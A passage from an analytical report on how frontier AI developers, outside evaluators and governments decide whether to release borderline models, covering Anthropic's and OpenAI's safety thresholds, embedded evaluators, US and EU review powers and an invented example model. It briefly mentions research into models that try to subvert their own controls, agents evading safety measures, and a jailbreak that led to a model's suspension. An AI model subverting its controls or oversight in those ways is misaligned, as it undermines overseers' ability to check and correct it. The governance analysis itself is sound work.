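Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold. A model crosses the current threshold if it could substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress reaches twice its earlier rate and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, making even faster progress seem likely. A model that could replace a junior researcher but not a senior one would have crossed the old threshold but would not meet the new substitution test.

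Anthropic revised the definition again in April and July 2026. In July, it specified that the threshold is not crossed while overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. It reasoned that whatever is slowing progress might continue to offset the help from AI. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The reasons are plausible, but the people who proposed these changes must also apply the threshold, and they proposed them as models were approaching it. In October, thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduced a critic's list of complaints, one of which was that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. That is well short of replacing every researcher, but it doesn't show how much faster AI progress has become.

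### Judges with a stake in the outcome

The people who decide on a release also bear much of the burden of delay. On 1 December 2026, the Greek technology site InfoCom reported OpenAI as saying that pausing the training and testing of its most capable models had hurt its competitive position. OpenAI added that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

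Safety and commercial decisions can fall close together. Anthropic's *Announcements* page shows that the company introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it called its most capable models for daunting technical work, on 9 November. The next day it began its roadshow, the presentations a company gives to investors before it first sells shares to the public. A chief executive in that position approves the risk assessments while asking investors to value the company highly. The dates don't show that this affected any finding.

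Insiders sometimes choose the costly option. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks. According to thezvi, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave further examples in reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, including a delay to Mythos, aggressive filtering of biological content and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these decisions came at substantial cost but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases.

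Such examples can't show how often commercial interests win, because a company can take credit for holding back a model but has little reason to announce that it released one over an internal objection.

The people who decide on releases can also change the rules. At OpenAI, the SAG reviews a proposed change to the Preparedness Framework, and leadership can then adopt it without the board's prior approval, though the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, but the board must consult the Trust and approve them before they take effect.

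OpenAI used this power in April 2025 to remove persuasion from the framework (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could not deploy a model that scored High for persuasion even with safeguards. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and often needed society-wide solutions. It now handles the risk through other policies, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning. The reason is serious, but the change also removed a fixed bar to release.

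In a smaller example from its first year under its policy, Anthropic disclosed in a review published in October 2024 that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed and less informative tests. The company was open about the lapse and may have been right about the interval, but it responded to missing a deadline by extending it.

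### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's rules also allow it to lower its requirements once it confirms that a rival has released a risky model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival, sharing information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasons that a careless release by another company raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce that risk, because an attacker blocked by OpenAI can use the other company's model.

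The strength of this argument depends on how many attackers would switch. Suppose 1,000 people want help with an attack, and 800 of them would move to the rival's model whatever OpenAI did. The other 200 would use only OpenAI's, perhaps because it is better or because they already pay for it. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of those 200, 10 succeed. If relaxed safeguards stop only 60%, 80 succeed. If the rival's safeguards stop 50%, OpenAI's relaxed safeguards are still comfortably more protective, so the only obstacle to relaxing them is the ban on meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and OpenAI decides whether the increase is meaningful.

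The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is also a weak defence against a race to the bottom, which OpenAI says it is meant to prevent. If every developer adopted the same clause, one careless company could lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own. The others would still be more protective than that company, but the average level of protection could fall a long way.

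The public acknowledgement is probably the most useful condition, because outsiders could then examine OpenAI's reasoning. But a rival's release can also affect the decision less visibly. When the SAG assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already create. The framework attaches none of the three conditions to that assessment. The group could therefore find weaker safeguards sufficient because of a rival's model without OpenAI invoking the clause, although the company promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

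### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

Anthropic made a broader change on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. It had earlier committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The new version separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and Anthropic said it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

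Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This could make the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

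The argument for continuing is sound if a pause would raise the risk from other developers' models by more than it reduced the risk from Anthropic's own. But nobody can measure that increase well, and a company that wants to keep going has a motive to overestimate it. Every leading developer could also make the same argument, including the least careful one if it believed itself to be responsible.

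Anthropic kept a commitment to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

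These conditions are hard to meet. Amodei has described the leading US companies as often only a few months apart, which makes a clear lead unlikely. Strong evidence about every competitor's precautions may be just as rare, if Anthropic finds them as hard to assess as OpenAI does. Neither commitment applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the case Anthropic gave as its reason for the change. Both commitments also depend on the AI research threshold, and therefore on the kind of judgement Anthropic made about Opus 4.6.

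Calvin's list, as thezvi quotes it, says the new version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic did drop that commitment, but it may still choose to stop, as it made explicit in April 2026. The current policy says it would "strongly consider" a pause even in situations the two commitments don't cover.

The new policy also adds requirements that the old promise lacked. If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to competitors, its Risk Report must compare its models and precautions with theirs and explain how the comparison affected the decision. If the argument about competitors plays a major role, both the board and the Trust must approve, so the chief executive would need the agreement of people who own no shares in the company.

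## The view that someone outside the company should decide or check

The strongest reason to bring in an outsider for undecided cases in particular is that honest reviewers could read the same results either way, so a small bias from the company's interest in releasing the model is enough to tip the decision. That interest matters little when the evidence is clear. If a model has just broken into a hardened system without help, its developer can't credibly claim that it lacks the ability.

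Suppose, as before, that approving an unsafe model is ten times as bad as rejecting a safe one, and that the developer must decide at once. It should reject any model with more than a 9.1% chance of being unsafe. If commercial pressure leads it to estimate the odds that a model is unsafe at half their true value, it will wrongly approve models whose chance of being unsafe is between 9.1% and 16.7%, and decide every other case correctly. If it estimates the odds at a tenth of their true value, the range extends to 50%. In both cases, an outside referee would not change the decision on a model with a 1% or 90% chance of being unsafe.

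If a company sorts the clear cases from the unclear ones itself, it can avoid outside review by calling a doubtful case clear. An outsider therefore needs to see some evidence on every model, even if the company decides most cases alone.

### Four powers over an undecided release

An outsider might have the power to see the evidence, publish an opinion on it, delay the release, or forbid it. Someone who can only see the evidence has to persuade the company in private. Publishing an opinion makes it harder for the company to overstate its case, because customers and legislators can compare the two accounts. The power to delay a release allows time for more tests, and the power to forbid it takes the final decision away from the company.

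An outsider can have the power to stop a model without having weaker powers. In June 2026, the US government stopped a model without a systematic evaluation. The researchers who now work inside Anthropic can see far more, but the company still decides what to release.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

*Embedded evaluators* are outside researchers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to them on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge the same day.

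Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators can see that evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic started with METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk but can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute those redactions in public without revealing what it had to remove.

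Other evaluators begin in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, where they carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors. Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception.

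Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will study at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it. This is a serious restriction for undecided cases, because a model waiting for approval is normally still internal. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

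Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported other objections. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

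In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz also quotes Apollo's rule that it can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

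### METR's opinion on Anthropic's research threshold

In one unclear case, METR has already published an opinion on whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's AI research threshold by helping to double the rate of AI progress. Anthropic estimated in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. It added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

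METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But Anthropic had publicly said that the models had not crossed the early warning threshold, and METR thought it plausible that they already had.

Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's broader estimate of the pace of Anthropic's work as about twice the earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. If the threshold used exactly this measure, a rule based on confidence intervals would be inconclusive, because the range contains the limit. Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who went further than the published review and wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

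Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its own policy. McCandlish is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who approve its risk reports, so his promise left that assessment to one of the people whose judgement METR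 had reviewed.

### What auditors can see and what they would need

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how far an outside opinion can be relied on. At AAL-1, which it describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as a whole. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

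Depending on the audit, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and see model internals, training processes, and records of how the company allocates computing power and makes decisions. METR's access to Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, although it excludes model architecture.

The level matters because an auditor who finds nothing may not have received the relevant records. METR and Redwood Research had this problem when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in for OpenAI. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they had planned two days at the company but needed six, spread over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

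Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding should list the assumptions it depends on and lapse when one of them no longer holds. For example, an auditor might clear a model on the assumption that it has no internet access, and the clearance would end when the developer connected it.

### US government access before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It sets up a voluntary process in which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. Tech Times reported in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

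The order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to write a testing framework. The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still not public on 13 October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) complains mainly that no criteria have been published. She accepts that governments may reasonably review such models and keep their test methods secret, but she argues that a developer should be able to predict whether the review will cover its model. Export-control officials have long published performance limits for computer hardware while keeping their assessment methods classified, and she thinks AI reviewers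 could do the same. She adds that nobody outside the process knows when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension or what happens when the 30 days run out.

In practice the government has used more power than the order provides. On 12 June, it issued an export-control directive that suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Sexton (2026) writes in *Check Before Launch* that the directive came after another company found a jailbreak and called officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. The suspension lasted 19 days by De Mooy's count. The government then lifted it without explaining its decision or what had made the model safe. Sexton concludes that the White House already has a standing veto over releases.

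### Draft laws, the White House accord and Hassabis's proposal

Two federal bills would create *independent verification organisations*, private auditors licensed by the government and paid by AI companies. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026 and introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, even during development.

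The auditor can therefore see the evidence and raise an alarm, while a politician has the power to forbid. Sexton objects that neither bill requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before its public release. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) noted in October that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. These are too infrequent to help with most individual releases. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6.2 Astra 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra and decided against releasing another version in between. But an auditor could still review how a company had handled its undecided cases, which might make the company more careful with the next one.

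Six companies promised outside evaluation in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a voluntary, one-page document with four layers of controls and audits. The accord doesn't specify how outsiders should conduct their reviews. OpenAI presents its four embedded assessors as part of its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

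The accord could still have legal effects. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign. A court might then ask why a developer released a doubtful model without outside review.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a US-led standards body. According to Business Standard, companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and this could later become mandatory. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and agents' attempts to get around safety measures, with quarterly updates. The same framework would apply to open and closed models from any country. Outsiders could see the evidence under voluntary review, and could also delay releases if review became mandatory.

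### The European Commission

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers of these outsiders. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

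A developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model, so these powers apply mainly once a model is on the market. They are therefore less useful against harms that can't be reversed, such as the release of model weights for anyone to download. A company that expects a recall may still choose to hold back a doubtful model.

### When the outsider cannot tell either

An outsider often faces the same inconclusive tests as the company. The result then depends on what the arrangement provides for that case.

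| Arrangement | Criteria the public can read | If the findings are inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's own capability thresholds | METR publishes its doubts and Anthropic decides |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion that Apollo will test | Apollo lists what it couldn't assess and OpenAI decides |
| Executive Order 14409 | None | No public rule |
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophic risk requires a report | No duty to decide before release |
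| White House accord | None for outside reviews | No rule |
| European Commission | The AI Act and its Code of Practice | It can require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" |

Of the standards here, only the Commission's clearly lets an outsider act on doubt, because a concern can be serious and well supported before anyone has proved the danger exists. The Commission and a developer could easily disagree, though, about whether a particular set of results justifies such a concern.

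De Mooy suggests limiting the US review to five outcomes. The government could let the release proceed, add conditions, limit who gets the model, delay the release for a fixed time to gather evidence, or restrict it under a named legal authority. It would have to give written reasons in each case. If the time ran out without a decision, the developer could release the model.

This default protects developers from officials who never decide, but it also lets an understaffed reviewer approve a dangerous model by doing nothing. Someone who thinks an unresolved danger should count as present would choose the opposite default, at least for biological weapons. A compromise would allow release at the deadline only with the safeguards that a model known to be dangerous would need.

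### Objections to outside review

Developers know far more about their models than outsiders do. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. Outsiders are at a particular disadvantage when they see only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

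One answer is to embed evaluators in the company, provided that it lets them talk to staff and read records. Evaluators don't have to know more than the company. METR questioned Anthropic's public claim largely by using figures from Anthropic's own private report. To do so, METR needed to understand the evidence and be free to publish a different reading of it.

Too few people may be available to do the work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton wants Congress to raise it to at least $100 million a year. By comparison, Anthropic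 and its evaluator Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

The shortage of outside evaluators is a reason to have them focus on undecided cases. Apollo's team of six can't audit everything OpenAI does, but testing four specific claims in four months is more realistic. The team would still miss dangers that the company hadn't thought to ask it about.

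Political influence is a stronger objection to a government veto. Sexton asks whether officials would have treated OpenAI as they treated Anthropic over Fable 5, given that Anthropic had fallen out with the Department of War. In an unclear case, an official has as much room for favouritism as a chief executive has for self-interest. Published criteria and written reasons would help, since a rival in the same position could then demand the same treatment. Private auditors would keep politicians out of the assessment, but under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce would still decide whether to act on their findings.

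Private auditors may depend on the company they check. Anthropic pays Accenture for evaluations and already runs a joint business group with it. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from developers for its work, but developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Access alone can influence an evaluator. When METR and Redwood drafted and redacted the Hugging Face report, they stood by their findings but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their judgement calls.

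A company that chooses its auditor can also consult several in turn and publish only the first favourable report. If five honest auditors each had an even chance of clearing a borderline model, independently of one another, the company would get at least one favourable report 97% of the time. Brundage and colleagues call for standard terms that prevent this kind of shopping for auditors, as well as disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors, and new ways of paying for audits. Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, so they have an interest in more auditing but also direct experience of these problems.

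The remaining objection is delay. A 30-day review takes up a third of a three-month lead, so on the earlier assumptions it causes a loss of 3.3, compared with 10 for rejecting a safe model and 100 for approving an unsafe one. If the review is certain to establish whether the model is safe, it is worthwhile for models with between a 3.3% and a 67% chance of being unsafe. If it has only an even chance of doing so, the range shrinks to between 6.7% and 33%. On these figures, a 30-day review could be worth the delay for doubtful models, but a government that reviewed every model would waste time on the clear ones.

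## Where these views part, shown on one borderline model

Heron is an invented model that passes 7 of 12 criteria. Two of its five failures are in biology, and the other three are minor faults that its engineers understand. Recent models score near the maximum on the biology tests whether or not they could guide a novice through making a weapon. The developer expects a rival to release a comparable model in about four weeks.

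With cutoffs at 9 and 4, Heron is undecided. The developer would have approved it if it had passed the two biology tests, so the verdict depends on two tests that can no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. Fixing two of the minor faults could also bring Heron to 9 passes, and the developer would then approve it under the rule with the biology question still unresolved. If either biology test were a hard block, the developer would reject Heron without counting the other tests.

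| View | What happens to Heron | Who acts | What users get | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the danger as present | The developer adds the protections for a model that can help make biological weapons, and holds Heron until they are ready | The safeguards team, then the company's leadership | Heron with filters that also stop some legitimate biology questions | A statement that the company could not rule out the danger |
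| Wait for evidence | The developer holds Heron and runs a harder biology trial | The testers | The previous model, or the rival's | A delay, if the company announces one |
| Judge inside the company | Release, restriction or delay, depending on how the decision-makers read the evidence | The chief executive, in some companies with a second officer | Whatever they decide | The company's own reasons, usually on release day |
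| Decide or check outside | The company decides after hearing an outside opinion, or an official delays or blocks the release | Embedded evaluators or a government office | Heron, unless the outsider can stop it and does | A second opinion, perhaps with redactions, or an official order |

These views can be combined, because precaution and waiting are about what to do with Heron, while the other two are about who decides. A chief executive could choose precaution and let embedded evaluators publish their own reading of the results. Precaution and waiting can also be combined with each other, as they were for Astra. The developer could release Heron with filters, run the trial, and remove the filters if the trial cleared the model.

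This combination fails if the filters aren't ready, because the developer must then choose between holding Heron back and releasing it without them. Inside judgement and outside review also conflict when the chief executive and the reviewer disagree, since only one of them can make the final decision.

### Which mistake costs more

People who would hold or restrict Heron have to believe that a wrong approval does far more harm than a delay and that holding Heron prevents some of that harm. The second belief is less certain if the rival's model will soon offer attackers the same help.

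People who would release Heron have to believe that it adds little to what an attacker can already get, or that delay itself does serious damage. Delay might, for example, keep a useful tool from medical researchers or send customers to a less careful company. The earlier cost formula can turn these beliefs into cutoffs, but only if someone puts numbers on them.

A controlled trial could change minds on both sides. The developer could compare novices who use Heron with novices who use models already on sale. If Heron helped no more than those models, holding it back would protect few people. If it helped much more, the argument about the rival would depend on how good the rival's model and safeguards were. Evidence on the harm from delay would have to include what users lost during earlier delays, since a company's lost revenue is a poor measure of harm to the public.

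Companies have published very little about how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025, revised 2026) examined the safety policies of 12 companies and found none that combined the severity of a harm with a probability the company would tolerate. xAI's policy on misuse refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, far below the figures in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Neither policy states how likely such harm must be before the company holds back a model.

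Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that in aviation, a regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for every company. AI developers each set their own thresholds and use them differently. Some won't release a model that crosses a threshold, while others respond by strengthening safeguards. If Heron had crossed the biology threshold, the first policy would have blocked its release and the second would have allowed it with filters, on the same evidence. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers often leave out the safety margins that the EU's code of practice calls for.

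Their review also lists as unsolved whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. In established risk management, an organisation can sometimes accept a worse risk in one place if it has reduced risk at least as much elsewhere. On that principle, the developer might accept Heron's biology risk because the model was safer than its predecessor in cybersecurity. A hard block forbids such trades. Ziosi and colleagues deliberately propose no solution, but they explain that AI risks are difficult to add up because the harms range from deaths to lost privacy, some are much easier to measure than others, and they can affect one another.

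### Whether more tests would settle it in time

People who favor waiting assume that a harder biology test exists and will give a clear answer soon enough to be worth the delay, while those who oppose it assume that the result will come too late or be as ambiguous as current results.

Suppose the developer will release Heron only if it gives dangerous help in less than 1% of serious attempts to get it. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed procedure for authorising AI systems, gives the number of trials needed if none of them produces dangerous help. At 95% confidence, the developer needs 29 such trials to show that the rate is below 10%, 299 to show that it is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%.

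A team could send Heron 299 written requests in an afternoon. Supervised trials in which novices try to carry out harmless laboratory procedures take much longer. If the developer could finish only 100 trials in four weeks, and none produced a dangerous result, it could show that the rate of such results is below 3% but not that it is below 1%. A test plan that allowed one dangerous result would need 473 trials to show a rate below 1%.

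These figures assume that the attempts are independent and resemble real use. If one team writes all 299 requests, the requests may all miss the same problems. Srivastava also requires the developer to set the limit before testing and to leave the question open if the upper end of the confidence interval is above that limit. The developer therefore couldn't run 100 trials, find that they supported only a 3% limit, and then adopt 3% as the limit.

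Ordinary risk management doesn't avoid the problem. In the standard approach Ziosi and colleagues describe, the developer assesses the risk, adds safeguards and assesses it again, then halts or recalls the model if the risk remains unacceptable. Repeating the same biology tests on Heron would again fail to show whether it has the dangerous ability. The developer could learn more by attacking the new filters, but this evidence has gaps too. The review cites a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, and notes that testers regularly miss weaknesses before release. It lists how a developer should act on such partial evidence as another open problem.

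Before delaying Heron, the developer could try the new test on older models whose abilities it knows better. If the test couldn't distinguish a weak model from a strong one, waiting for Heron's result would be pointless. If it could, people who doubted the value of waiting would have a good reason to reconsider. Companies could also publish how long their past investigations took and how many gave an answer, since one quick success with Astra's hacking ability is a poor guide to how long a biology investigation would take or whether it would give an answer.

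### What happens while nobody has decided

Suppose the reviewers still disagree after the four weeks. The developer withholds Heron if its procedure requires someone to approve a release, but releases it if the procedure requires an objection to block one.

Supporters of holding undecided models by default have to believe that these models are dangerous often enough, and the harm permanent enough, to justify holding back the safe ones too, while supporters of release by default have to believe that reviewers who lose nothing by delaying will rarely reach a decision. The best evidence would be a record of undecided models showing how long each one waited, who ended the wait, and whether it turned out to be dangerous. Developers have publicly settled too few such cases to provide that record.

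R-BED shows what a more precise default could look like. It has five possible outcomes, and three of them lie between deploying a system and stopping it:

- *Restrict* allows use only within stated limits on scope, scale, duration and users.
- *Escalate* passes the decision to a higher authority, and nobody may extend the system's use in the meantime.
- *Remediate* requires the developer to fix the fault and have the system independently retested before its use can grow.

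Full deployment isn't allowed while a question tied to a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. Every authorisation also has an expiry date. The default for Heron is therefore no general release.

The developer could restrict Heron instead, but only with a control outside the model that tests have shown blocks dangerous biological help. Offering Heron to 5% of customers would not be enough, because fewer people could misuse the model but those with access still could. If the filter were untested, the developer would have to escalate the decision or remediate by testing and improving the filter. Because the possible harm is so serious, neither the head of the business nor the head of the evaluation team could approve the release.

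R-BED allows exceptions. Each one needs a written reason, a named approver and an expiry date, and the evidence stays marked as unresolved. A chief executive could still release Heron because of the rival, but the company would have a record of the override. But an expiry date would have little effect on a model whose weights anyone can download.

Nobody has yet shown that R-BED improves decisions. Srivastava, an independent researcher, published it on 5 November 2026 with one invented example, a customer service agent that can issue refunds. All 25 attempts to get an excessive refund fail, but the confidence interval for the success rate reaches 13.7%, above the 10% limit, so the question stays unresolved. After the company adds a separate check on refunds, 60 attempts by an independent reviewer also fail, and the interval now reaches only 6.0%. R-BED still permits at most a 30-day pilot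 on 5% of customer requests, because there is no evidence from realistic use that the agent never completes an unauthorised refund. Srivastava proposes seven studies of the method but has run none. R-BED is also written for AI systems in general, and a frontier model's knowledge of biology may be much harder to judge than the number of refunds blocked.

A default for public release also does not settle whether the developer's own staff may use Heron. Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about how developers approve internal use than about how they approve public releases, even though staff often get the most advanced systems first. Unless the developer reviews staff use separately, as OpenAI does, the default might protect only Heron's customers.

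### Whether a fixed rule survives pressure better than judgement

Supporters of a fixed rule have to believe that executives with a rival four weeks behind them will read unclear results in their own favour, and that they would find it harder to break a written rule than to skew their judgement. Supporters of judgement have to believe that the rule will often be wrong about individual models. Heron supports their case, because a hard block based on a biology test that is no longer informative could stop a harmless model. They can also argue that a company under enough pressure will rewrite the rule anyway.

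The study of 12 frameworks gives some evidence of how firm the written rules are. Researchers at SaferAI scored each document on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs its decisions, and each of these four areas counts equally. Scores run from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard. A firm promise to act scores higher than a statement that the company "may" act. Two researchers scored the documents first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

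Overall scores were low, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Companies scored much higher on whether their frameworks define how they make go/no-go decisions. The table shows those scores beside two others that would matter for Heron.

| Company | How it makes go/no-go decisions | Halting development if safeguards fall short | People who can challenge management |
|---|---|---|---|
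| Anthropic | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| G42 | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Meta | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Amazon | 75% | 25% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Magic | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Naver | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 0% |

According to Stelling and colleagues, the six companies that scored 75% state clearly when a model may be deployed, who decides, and on what basis. xAI's and Cohere's protocols were vague. On the study's scale, 50% means a structured approach with important gaps.

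A high score in the first column doesn't mean that a rule binds the company. OpenAI earned 75%, although its leadership makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. An outsider could use such a framework to work out who would decide about Heron, but couldn't predict the decision. The other columns also suggest that companies aren't firmly bound, since no company scored above 50% for committing to halt development or for having people who can challenge management.

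The study grades companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a company that ignored its own detailed policy would score well, while a careful company with a thin policy would score badly. As an example of a company departing from its policy, Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. Companies also get credit for describing a process, whether or not it is any good.

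Some scores are also open to dispute. xAI received 50% for halting development, even though the researchers call its commitment heavily hedged. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall. Anthropic, Google and Meta have since revised their policies, and Anthropic's scores predate the change to its pause commitment.

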